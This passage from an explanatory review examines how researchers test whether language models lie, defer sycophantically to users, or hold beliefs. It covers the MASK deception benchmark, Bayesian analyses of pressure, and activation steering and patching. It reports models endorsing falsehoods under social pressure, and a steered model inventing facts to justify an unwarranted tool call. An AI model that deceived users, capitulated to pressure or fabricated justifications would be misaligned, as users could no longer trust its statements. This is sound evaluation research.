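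The test can also mistake a sincere statement for a lie, because a pressure prompt may change what the model believes. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, but a scenario can have the same effect without offering any. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Alibaba's Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen for that conversation, its statement would differ from its neutral answer without being a lie.

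Role-play can also be mistaken for lying. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. MASK would count the reply as a lie. Most of the Google models that researchers asked judged MASK's prompts much less likely to come from real use than a set of actual developers' prompts, though the question itself may have made them suspicious. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written MASK's prompts. Implausible scenarios invite role-play, but making them more convincing may change what the model believes.

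Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that MASK's labels are right. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, they asked it to step out of its role and say whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This makes it less likely that the prompts had changed GPT-4o's beliefs for good. However, the follow-up is essentially another neutral question, so a model trained to answer neutral questions falsely could repeat its false answer.

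It is also unclear how well MASK scores predict deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a social deduction game and found no statistically significant relationship. With only 12 models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and skill at deceiving in a game differs from willingness to deceive.

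### Consistency without belief, and belief without consistency

A model could memorise "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and repeat it in response to every paraphrase of the question, yet never use it to plan a trip. Adding related questions makes memorisation a less likely explanation for consistent answers, but a model can memorise those answers too, and a skilled liar would also answer consistently.

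Developers can also train a model to be consistent. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 100 facts it had got wrong. After training on reworded questions and answers, it was right 92.4% of the time on neutral questions but only 30.9% under the stress tests. A second method trained it to keep its answer the same whatever text came before the question, which raised accuracy under the stress tests to 60.6%. The researchers warn that this method could also make false claims harder to correct.

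Belief doesn't require perfect consistency either. Someone can know that Monday is a public holiday and still agree to a meeting at the office that day because they failed to connect the two. Hase and colleagues point out that a strict standard would exclude many of the beliefs that people sincerely express, and they treat consistency as a matter of degree. One inconsistent answer out of five can trigger MASK's "no belief" label, so the label is best read as a decision not to accuse the model of lying.

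Where contradictions occur can be more informative than their number. If a model says "Sydney" in 10 of 100 conversations, and those 10 share only awkward wording, it may have a belief that it sometimes fails to retrieve. If all 10 come from guests at the Sydney hotel, the incentive is a much better explanation.

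## Answers that change when the user disagrees

When a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra, a user can push back by stating a different opinion, expressing doubt without giving a reason, or making an argument. They can also reveal something about themselves that hints at how much they know or which answer they would like. The model might change its answer in any of these cases, but some give it a better reason to do so than others.

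| Pressure | Example | When it counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | "I think it's Sydney" | When the user is often right about such questions |
| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" | When the user says this more often after wrong answers than after right ones |
| Argument | "The capital is usually the largest city" | When the argument is good, whoever gives it |
| Cue about the user | "I teach geography in Perth" | When it bears on how reliable the user's opinion is |

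Early work on sycophancy tested how models respond to cues about the user. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and co-authors gave models short biographies of invented users, some liberal and some conservative, and counted how often the models chose the answer that such a user would favour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and co-authors used factual questions. They compared a model's answers with and without a remark suggesting a particular answer, and they challenged correct answers by asking whether the model was sure. *SWAY* (2026) treats the 2023 paper as the start of controlled experiments on sycophancy.

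These designs measure how often an answer changes. To interpret a change, a tester also needs to know how much the answer should have changed.

### How much a user's word is worth

When a model changes its answer after a user disagrees, that doesn't by itself show that the model is saying something it doesn't believe, because what other people say is evidence. Most people know the capitals of distant countries only because someone told them, and a model that ignored its users could never accept a correction.

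Bayes' rule shows how much a model should change its credence, or degree of belief, when a user disagrees. Suppose a question has four options, and the model's credence is 0.8 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.05 in each of the others. The user says B. This user is right 60% of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly, so they pick each wrong option 13.3% of the time. The model should multiply its credence in each option by the probability that the user would say B if that option were right, then divide each product by their total, 0.18.

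| Option | Credence before | Chance of the user saying B if this option is right | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The model should become much less sure of A but still answer A. If r is the share of questions that the user gets right, B overtakes A only when

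0.1 × r > 0.8 × (1 − r) ÷ 3

which means that the user must be right more than about 73% of the time.

The threshold depends on the question. With ten options and the same credences in A and B, it falls to 47%, because a mistaken user has nine wrong options and is unlikely to pick B by chance. It rises when B is a popular mistake. If three-quarters of the user's errors on the four-choice question were B, the user would have to be right 86% of the time. Sydney is a popular wrong answer for Australia's capital, so a user's choosing it is weak evidence that it is correct. The threshold also rises when the model is more confident in A, as models tend to be with famous facts. A model with a credence of 0.99 in Canberra and 0.005 in Sydney shouldn't switch unless the user is right more than 98% of the time, even if the user's mistakes are spread evenly.

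A user who only expresses doubt gives the model less reason to change its credences than one who states an opinion, because doubt doesn't favour any particular alternative. Suppose a user asks "Are you sure?" after 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The model's credence in its answer, A, should fall from 0.8 to 0.67, while its credence in B should rise only from 0.1 to 0.17. If the user asks this after every answer, the model's credences should stay the same.

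A model that switches its answer too easily may be gullible rather than insincere, meaning that it gives the user's word too much weight and believes its new answer. A model that defers to the user gives the same wrong answer without believing it, so the tester has to look at what changes besides the answer.

If the model is updating on evidence, it should be more willing to change its answer when the speaker is more reliable, and a claim from the user should affect it about as much as the same claim from another equally reliable source. The new answer should also carry over into later reasoning, so a model persuaded that Sydney is Australia's capital should calculate a ten-hour drive from Melbourne to parliament. If the model is only agreeing to please the user, it should stop agreeing when the user won't see the answer.

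### Whether the change follows the speaker's reliability

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. They had another model choose the most plausible wrong option for this claim.

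When the researchers attributed the same claim to different sources, an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, changed far more answers than the user did. The models also adopted the claim more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. In another experiment, the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer sided with the more trustworthy source, often by a large margin. If they had changed answers only to please the user, they would have sided with the user instead.

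In one test, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Unless users are more reliable than third parties, that extra influence looks like deference. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to measure it. The tester first asks the model for a probability, then adds an unnamed person's prediction, and finally attributes that prediction to the user. At each step, the tester compares the model's probability with the one Bayes' rule gives.

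A model can give more weight to more reliable advice and still change its confidence by the wrong amount. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set both its answer and its stated accuracy. Most of their analysis concerns Google's Gemma 3 12B. When the advice opposed Gemma's answer, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and it gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Because the advice was attributed to another model, a wish to please the user is an unlikely explanation.

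Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (13.1% of the time) than when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx" (32.5%). Some of the changes when the answer was hidden came from random sampling and the altered prompt, so a tester needs to know how often answers change without any advice. The comparison also means that a low rate of switching can reflect a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text as well as a firm belief.

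### Pressure from users, other models and tools

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) varied the source of a wrong answer and the quality of the arguments for it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small tuned assistant, on 400 humanities questions for which it normally gave the right answer a probability above 80%. Three other models supplied arguments for the same wrong answer, with one version persuasive and another almost nonsensical. They put these arguments in the user's message, in turns marked as the assistant's own, or in the result of a tool call. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

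| How the arguments reached the model | Persuasive arguments | Nonsensical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed perspectives in the user's message | 35.8% | 10.3% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Three named models in the user's message, with the line about agreement | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| The assistant's own earlier turns, with that line | 97.8% | 93.0% |
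| A tool result, with that line | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The model switched its answer 44% of the time when a user insisted on the wrong answer without giving an argument. The user was also rude, saying they had "no patience for incorrect answers", so the figure reflects the effects of both a stated opinion and social pressure.

The quality of the arguments made a large difference when they appeared in the user's message but almost none when they appeared in a tool result. Trusting a tool more than a user is reasonable, since tools usually return accurate information, but a careful reader would become suspicious if the tool's reasons made no sense. The model seems to have relied on the source of the arguments without evaluating the arguments themselves.

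The model also didn't weigh opinions as Bayes' rule would. If the other models were independent and equally reliable, a correct dissenter would cancel one of two wrong opinions, leaving about the same effect as a single wrong opinion. But when all three opinions appeared in the user's message, the model switched its answer only 5.3% of the time. A dissenter who gave the right answer without reasons was nearly as effective at preventing a switch. Perhaps a reminder of the answer the model already favoured was enough to restore that answer.

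The researchers ended each prompt partway through the sentence giving the answer, so the model had no room to reason. They then classified its activations at layer 25 by whether they were closer to the average for the wrong answer or the right one. The percentages therefore describe the model's internal state just before it answers, and its written replies to an ordinary user might differ.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied how the user presented themselves, from uncertain to confident, then expert, then authoritative. Each step increased answer switching by about 16 percentage points on humanities questions and on questions that required calculation. But the steps combine confidence with expertise, and a study covered in a later section found that claimed expertise alone made almost no difference. To separate the two, a tester could have a hesitant geographer and a confident dentist make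 the same claim about the capital.

When a user disagreed without giving a reason, the answer changed on 65.5% of questions that required calculation but on only 34% of biology questions that required recall. The researchers suggest that a model can check a stored fact more easily than an answer that takes several steps to work out. If so, a model should be less likely to change an answer like Canberra, which it only has to recall.

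### Nineteen ways to say the same false thing

The wording of a claim can also signal how far to trust it. "London might be the capital of France" deserves less weight than "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London." In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) sorted such expressions of belief into 19 types, which differ in grammatical form, source, certainty or tone. They wrote roughly 66,000 false statements of these types and tested nine base and nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

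After each statement, the researchers asked both "Is London the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model counted as following the statement only if it answered yes to the first and no to the second. This prevented a general preference for "yes" or "no" from affecting the result. They also excluded facts that the model got wrong even without a false statement before the question.

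Averaged across the models, appeals to authority were among the most persuasive types and tentative statements were among the least, which is consistent with updating on evidence. But commands such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London" and emotional appeals such as "Just accept the goddamn truth" were also unusually persuasive. Neither gives any extra reason to believe the claim, and a sensible listener might well trust it less. Some of the other types are poor tests of belief. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, "yes" may just be correct within the supposition.

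In most pairs, the instruction-tuned model followed the false statements less often than its base model did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version followed them 10.6% more. Tuning Llama 3.2 1B made little difference for most types of statement, but the tuned version was much more likely to follow claims that cited a source. Larger Llama and Gemma models generally followed the statements less than smaller ones, while the tuned Qwen3 models followed them often at every size.

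The models in each pair differ in more than preference tuning. The same behaviour may also have different causes in base models and assistants. If a document begins with the claim that London is the capital of France, the claim will plausibly appear again, so a base model may repeat it only because it fits the text. An assistant that gives the same answer may have accepted the claim or may be going along with the user.

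### When the user will not see the answer

If models agree with users to please them, they should agree less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, the researchers told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. They checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information when it mattered.

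The user's false claim changed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This fits better with the idea that the claim changed the model's view of the question for that conversation. It is good evidence against the idea that the model works out the right answer but gives a different one because the user is listening.

However, if preference tuning rewarded agreement in many conversations, a model might agree out of habit whenever a user's opinion appears in the prompt, no matter who will read the answer. The stated scoring rule also gave the models little reason to please the user, even in the visible condition. A version of the test that offered a reward for the user's approval in one condition and for accuracy in the other would show whether a stronger motive to please changes the models' answers.

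### After the model gives way

If a model has come to believe the user, it should use the new answer when the conversation moves on. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) has the clearest examples of models continuing from a claim they had first rejected. In the paper, a core belief is one that many others depend on, so giving it up would mean revising much else. People usually keep core beliefs, such as that two plus two is four, even when they can't answer a sceptic's argument against them.

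The researchers tried to persuade 16 commercial assistants of five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was faked, that two plus two is five, and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They offered no evidence. Some prompts appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the assistant had learned everything from data it couldn't check, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of argument. The researchers held five conversations with each assistant about each claim.

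Every model gave way to at least one kind of pressure. The eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave way to appeals to the relationship. Several of the eight tested in February 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted those appeals but yielded to the sceptical arguments and the criticism of their style. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood, or only suspended judgement, in as few as one conversation out of five. The results therefore show that the models can be made to give way, but not how often an ordinary user would make them do so.

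The sceptical argument applies equally to everything a model learned in training. If it were sound, it would be a reason to suspend judgement about both Madrid and Barcelona, not to prefer Barcelona. A model that endorses Barcelona therefore can't be responding to the argument as evidence. The final prompts also demanded that the model agree, drop its caveats and state the falsehood as "our shared ground", so some of the models may simply have followed an instruction.

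After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a world in which ships fade into haze instead of sinking below the horizon and the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues point out that people also draw consequences from their beliefs, but they accept that GPT-4o could equally have been reasoning from a supposition. The lyrical style suggests that it was telling a story. Asking it to calculate the flying time from Chile to Australia would have been more informative, because that question doesn't ask for a description of the flat Earth.

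The paper also reports whether a model returned to its original answer later in the same conversation, which is a limited way to re-test a belief. How this worked is unclear, because according to the methods section each run stopped as soon as the model gave way, but according to the results caption every conversation continued for 20 turns. Even a clear return would be hard to interpret, because the user was still applying pressure.

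A better re-test would change who is asking. Suppose a model has agreed with a user about Sydney, and a message then says that the user has left and a travel agent has taken over and needs the driving time from Melbourne to parliament. If the model took the user's remark as evidence, it should still calculate ten hours, because the remark is just as informative after the user leaves. If it was deferring to the user, it should return to seven and a half.

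The tester should also run a version that keeps the user's remark but deletes the model's reply agreeing with it. Results from Gemma suggest that models stick to an answer partly because it appears in the conversation as their own. If the model calculates ten hours only when its earlier "Sydney" is visible, it is probably staying consistent with its own words.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

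A model can score well on sycophancy tests by never changing its mind. Shapira and colleagues checked for this by including questions the models had first got wrong and having the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But Opus was also much harder to correct, adopting the credible source's suggestions only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

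Telling the models not to be sycophantic had a similar effect. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less responsive to credible sources. Across the interventions on these four assistants, the drop in agreement with users and the drop in responsiveness to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87. A tester who reported only the first drop would mistake general unresponsiveness for better judgement.

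Training can separate the two, at least in artificial tasks. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built two tasks in which a program can calculate what the model should believe after every message. In one, the model has a list of possible rules and learns from the messages whether certain triples of numbers fit the hidden rule. If the triple 3, 8, 1 fits, the rule can't be "ascending order", but it could be "the sum is greater than 10". If a later message corrects this and says the triple doesn't fit, the model should rule out the sum rule and restore "ascending order" as a possibility. In the other task, the model diagnoses a fault in an electrical circuit.

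The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B to track the evidence. After each message, they rewarded it according to how closely the possibilities it listed matched the correct ones:

reward = number of possibilities in both lists ÷ number in either list

The training examples covered holding a belief steady and revising it after a correction. None included irrelevant pressure, such as an authority figure contradicting the evidence. The table shows each version's failure rate on new examples of the task it was trained on.

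| Failure | Rules: before → after training | Circuits: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its belief although the evidence hasn't changed | 47.0% → 6.0% | 43.2% → 12.1% |
| Doesn't revise its belief correctly after a correction | 60.0% → 8.0% | 62.7% → 15.9% |
| Gives in to irrelevant remarks | 83.7% → 18.6% | 95.4% → 16.3% |

Before training, appeals to authority harmed the models' answers more than flattery or stress did. After training, the models accepted corrections more readily and resisted pressure better. Instructions explaining how to track the evidence helped much less, and sometimes made the model worse. The failure rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because an example counted as a failure if any of several attempts failed. The test of irrelevant remarks also used only 43 examples for each task.

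Xu and colleagues also stopped the conversations at various points and asked the model to rank all the possibilities. Under irrelevant pressure, the untrained model gave lower ranks to possibilities that the evidence supported, which suggests the pressure changed more than the wording of its answer. But sometimes the model ranked a supported possibility first and still left it out when stating what it believed.

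## Changing an internal representation to see whether behaviour follows

A user's claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney may change several things inside the model at once, such as what it represents about Australia, how inclined it is to agree, and which word it is about to write. Varying the prompt can't change one of these while holding the others fixed, but a researcher with access to the activations can try to do so by keeping the prompt the same and editing a single representation.

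Editing a representation can also show whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. In the invented two-number model described earlier, the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how closely the words in a sentence go together. The two always agree for plain statements about capitals. A probe that reads the first number is therefore right every time on these statements, but the model might still use only the second number to answer.

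### Three ways to edit an activation

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the model's activations while it runs, at a strength α that the researcher picks:

new state = old state + α × v

Ablation removes something to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction u of length 1, the researcher multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in u, adds up the products (written "old state · u") and subtracts that much of u:

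new state = old state − (old state · u) × u

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves the state at one layer and position, and inserts it while the model processes a different prompt:

new state = state at the same layer and position in the source run

After each kind of edit, the later layers run as usual.

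Suppose the invented model must label "The capital of Australia is Sydney", whose vector is (−1, −2), as true or false. One version sets the log-odds of "true" at 3 times the first number, and another at 1.5 times the second. Both versions label the Sydney sentence "true" about 5% of the time and the Canberra sentence, whose vector is (1, 2), "true" about 95% of the time. The researcher can steer with v = (2, 0) and α = 1, ablate the direction (1, 0), or patch in the Canberra vector.

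| Edit to the Sydney statement | New vector | "True" if the model uses the first number | "True" if the model uses the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −2) | 5% | 5% |
| Steering | (1, −2) | 95% | 5% |
| Ablation | (0, −2) | 50% | 5% |
| Patching | (1, 2) | 95% | 95% |

Steering and ablation reveal which version uses the first number. Patching affects both versions because it replaces the whole vector. A researcher can make it more precise by copying only the part of the state that lies along one direction, or by patching a single attention head. (A later section covers heads that carry a user's opinion.)

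### From an edit to a belief

Researchers who treat such an edit as evidence of belief rely on an argument like this, where P might be the claim that Australia's capital is Canberra:

1. A representation inside the model encodes that P.
2. Changing this representation alone changes the model's behaviour as a change of belief in P would.
3. A state that encodes P and affects behaviour in this way plays the role of a belief that P.
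4. Therefore, the model has a state that plays the role of a belief that P.

The third premise fits the functional definition of belief, but it covers only a belief's typical effects and omits its typical causes, such as evidence. An edit bypasses these causes, so it reveals only what the state does once it is in place. The researcher should also check that the same state changes when the model reads good evidence about the capital. Otherwise the state might be acceptance rather than belief, since acceptance can guide behaviour in much the same way.

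Whether the second premise is true depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. A weak test checks whether the edit changes the model's label for a statement from "true" to "false". The label could change even if the edit altered only what the model reports and not what it believes. A strong test looks for changes in inferences and choices that never mention truth. If an edit changes Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney, the model should calculate that the drive from Melbourne to parliament takes ten hours, and it should book a flight to Sydney for someone visiting parliament. It should also still place France's parliament in Paris, because the edit was supposed to change only one belief.

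### Edits that flip a label or a word

Most experiments on truth representations have been weak tests. Marks and Tegmark measured changes in labels, as did Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) in *How Context Shapes Truth*. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured changes in the next word of a sentence. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) came closest to a strong test in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, because they also examined the model's written reasoning.

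| Study | Models | Behaviour measured | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 base models | Labels TRUE and FALSE | Weak |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | 16 open models, default and chat | Probability of the correct next word | Weak |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Four instruction-tuned models | Switches between true and false | Weak |
| Lu and colleagues | Eight instruction-tuned models | Answers and written reasoning | In between |

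None of them compared a matched pair, so they can't show what preference tuning changes. (A later section covers interventions at different training stages.)

Before steering anything, Marks and Tegmark used patching to find out where a model represents the truth of a statement. They wrote two prompts that began with the same labelled examples. One ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other with the true statement that Toronto is. They then copied the state from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and one position at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the model towards the label TRUE:

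score = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

In the 13-billion-parameter model, copying had a large effect in three places: over the name of the city, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt. At the end of the prompt, the output step already turned the state into words such as "true". At the end of the statement, the model had read the whole statement but did not yet have to answer. Marks and Tegmark thought a representation of truth was likely to be found there, at the end of the statement, and later steered the model at that point.

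The effect over the city's name shows why the argument needs its first premise. Replacing Chicago with Toronto flips the label only because the model is now judging a different statement, so a representation can control the answer without encoding whether the statement is true.

Adarsh and colleagues steered four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters along difference-in-means directions. In Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, at least 98% of outputs switched between true and false, except on one dataset, where Llama's rate was 71%. Qwen's rates ranged from 11% to 100%. These are the best rates the researchers found across layers and steering strengths, and they report no comparison with random directions.

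It is also unclear what these directions encode. In the study's main experiments, the researchers told the model to support or refute a statement, then compared its internal state before a true answer with its internal state before a false one. A direction found this way might represent what the model is about to say, regardless of what it believes.

In the main experiments, the researchers compared the direction that separated true from false answers with and without background text in the prompt. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never fully matched. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training moved the direction further than text that agreed with it. A researcher who finds a truth direction from statements about capitals with no background text may therefore be editing along the wrong direction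 once a user has argued for Sydney.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided truth labels. They stopped a sentence at a point such as "The city of Riga is in", steered the last state along a truth direction and measured the change in the log-probability of "Latvia". To allow for edits that affect every word, they did the same for a random word of equal length:

effect = (change for the correct word − change for the random word, steering towards true) − (the same difference, steering towards false)

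For example, suppose steering towards true raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and the random word by 0.1, while steering towards false lowers "Latvia" by 0.3 and raises the random word by 0.1. The effect is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The researchers divided each effect by the variation their statistical model left unexplained and took the absolute value. The average over 48 combinations of model and dataset was 0.44 for their own probe's direction, 0.41 for the one from Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for difference in means.

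So truth directions affect some words more than others, but the result is weak evidence about any particular belief. The researchers added the same vector whichever city the sentence named, so the vector can't contain the information that Riga is in Latvia, which the model had to supply itself. Steering may have changed how strongly the model favoured an answer it already represented, rather than which answer it represented.

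### Edits that change the reasoning

Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction closely tracked the model's answers. Steering the model along this direction made it judge news headlines as more positive or more negative. Steering also changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

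The same direction affected judgements of fact. The researchers asked the model to reason in writing and then say whether one word comes before another in the alphabet. When they steered it against the right answer, it often produced false reasoning that led logically to the wrong one. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it said that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered one way and the classification of toads as frogs when steered the other. All eight models produced more of this coherent but false reasoning when steered harder against the truth.

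The model's reasoning changed along with its label, as it would if the model believed that "i" comes before "h". But the direction seems too broad to encode a belief about the alphabet, because it separates good from bad as well as true from false. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis and interpret it as a signal for whether the model endorses a claim. In smaller models, it matched the model's own answers better than it matched the correct answers. That would be expected if it represented belief, since beliefs can be false, but also if it represented the answer the model was about to give. The researchers took the direction from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, which they say contains the model's decision.

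The questions also still asked whether a claim was right, and the reasoning was about that claim. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis would have little influence on a sum such as 3 + 8, where the model doesn't have to take a stance. If so, the axis would probably fail the strong test. Steering might make a model agree that Sydney is the capital and defend the idea in a paragraph, but the model might still calculate that the drive to parliament takes seven and a half hours.

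### Representing a fact and representing a decision

Reasoning that fits an edited answer isn't good evidence of an edited belief, because models also invent reasons for decisions that researchers impose on them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two models trained to reason in writing, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a weather service. A probe could accurately predict each model's decision before the model had written any reasoning.

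The researchers took the difference between the average state before a tool call and the average state before a reply without one. They added this vector to make a call more likely or subtracted it to make one less likely. At the highest strengths, 11% to 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering.

In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it still notes that the tool adjusts the volume, but then rationalizes using it and sets the volume to 100. Steering changed the model's decision even though the model still correctly stated what the tool does.

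Two other language models classified how steering had changed Qwen's reasoning. On one benchmark, they agreed about 58 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 53 of these, the steered model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call.

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with a true/false direction from an unrelated task, whose activations were of similar size. This flipped no decisions on either benchmark. A strong push in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to produce a tool call, and the direction for calling a tool differs from the direction for truth. Facts could still influence tool calls, because a general truth direction contains nothing about whether a music player is available, and editing the representation of that fact might well have changed the decision.

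A model that books travel could mislead a researcher in the same way. Steering a representation of "book the Sydney flight" might change the booking and produce a fluent explanation that parliament is in Sydney, without changing what the model represents about the capital in any other task. To tell whether an edit changed the belief or only the action, the researcher should test several consequences that don't share an action, such as the driving time, the flight and the weather a visitor to parliament should expect. An edited belief should affect all three. It would also help to edit the model's internal states only at the words that express the fact. Lu and colleagues steered every token position, and Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so their edits could influence each sentence of the reasoning directly.

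### Why an accurate probe can choose an unused direction

An edit may fail to change behaviour because the probe identified the wrong direction, even if the model does use the fact. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied this problem using people's birth years. They gave Llama-2-7B, a base model, prompts that named a person born in the twentieth century and ended with "was born in 19". A probe predicted the birth year from the model's state at the end of the name.

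To test the probe's direction u, they took one person born in, say, the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and copied only the part of the state along u:

new state = first person's state + (second person's state · u − first person's state · u) × u

If the model uses this direction for birth years, the edit should move its prediction for the first person towards the 1980s. With ordinary regression, the probe fitted the birth years well, but the edit did not change the model's prediction.

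The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Emneby and colleagues divide the activations into directions that vary independently of one another. The probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the birth year ÷ (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so λ is zero. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, which gives it a weight of 0.25. Another barely varies at all. By chance, it has a covariance of 0.00001 with the birth year, and its variance is 0.000001, so its weight is 10. The probe now points mostly along a direction that the model may never use. With λ/n set to 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.00001. (These figures are invented.)

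Regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and chose the one whose direction worked best when they edited the model. They compared this direction with the one found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the direction whose edits have the intended effect, regardless of the probe's accuracy.

| Method | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the model's decade after the edit | Angle from the DAS direction |
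|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors are averages of squared differences. Without any edit, the error was 13.7, so the most accurate probe was useless for changing the model's answer. Ridge regression produced a direction close to the DAS one, although it used the edits only to choose the penalty. But an error of 7.1 still means the model was typically about 2.7 decades off, compared with 3.7 without an edit.

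Testing the probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. On new names, the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, enough to warn a careful researcher. But in a tiny transformer trained on an artificial process, an ordinary probe remained very accurate on new data, and changing the representation along its direction still had almost no effect.

This theory doesn't directly cover logistic regression or difference in means, which most truth probes use. But as the penalty grows, the ridge regression direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target, which for true/false labels is the difference in means. Difference in means should therefore avoid the low-variance directions that distort ordinary regression. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that edits along the difference in means changed the model's labels far more than edits along the logistic regression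 direction. In Llama-2-7B, however, edits became less effective when the penalty was too large, which may help explain why difference in means had the weakest effect in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test.

The birth-year test is still weak by the standard used here, because the edit changes the digit that states the birth year. A stronger version would have the model answer whether the person could have watched the 1969 Moon landing live.

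### Damage, repair and the next word

Even a well-chosen direction can produce a misleading result if the edit disrupts the model more broadly. A model pushed hard enough may get Australia's capital wrong because the edit has damaged its ability to answer any question. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen argue about controversial claims, only 67% of its arguments counted as sound at the strongest setting against the claims, and 37% at the strongest setting in favour. Damage explains only part of this, because some of the claims were conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are hard to defend soundly. A researcher can measure the damage by applying edits of the same size in random directions and checking whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly.

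An edit can also produce the expected answer through pathways the model doesn't otherwise use. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warn that this can happen when an edit pushes activations to values that never normally occur. Emneby and colleagues cite this warning and reduced the risk by copying values from other people's names instead of inventing them.

The opposite problem is that the model may undo the edit. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, two of them Gemma models, and found signs of this in the four from the Qwen and Llama families. The models read long strings of letters generated by a process that moves between hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every letter. The paper uses "belief" to mean these probabilities, and a probe could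 read them from the models' activations.

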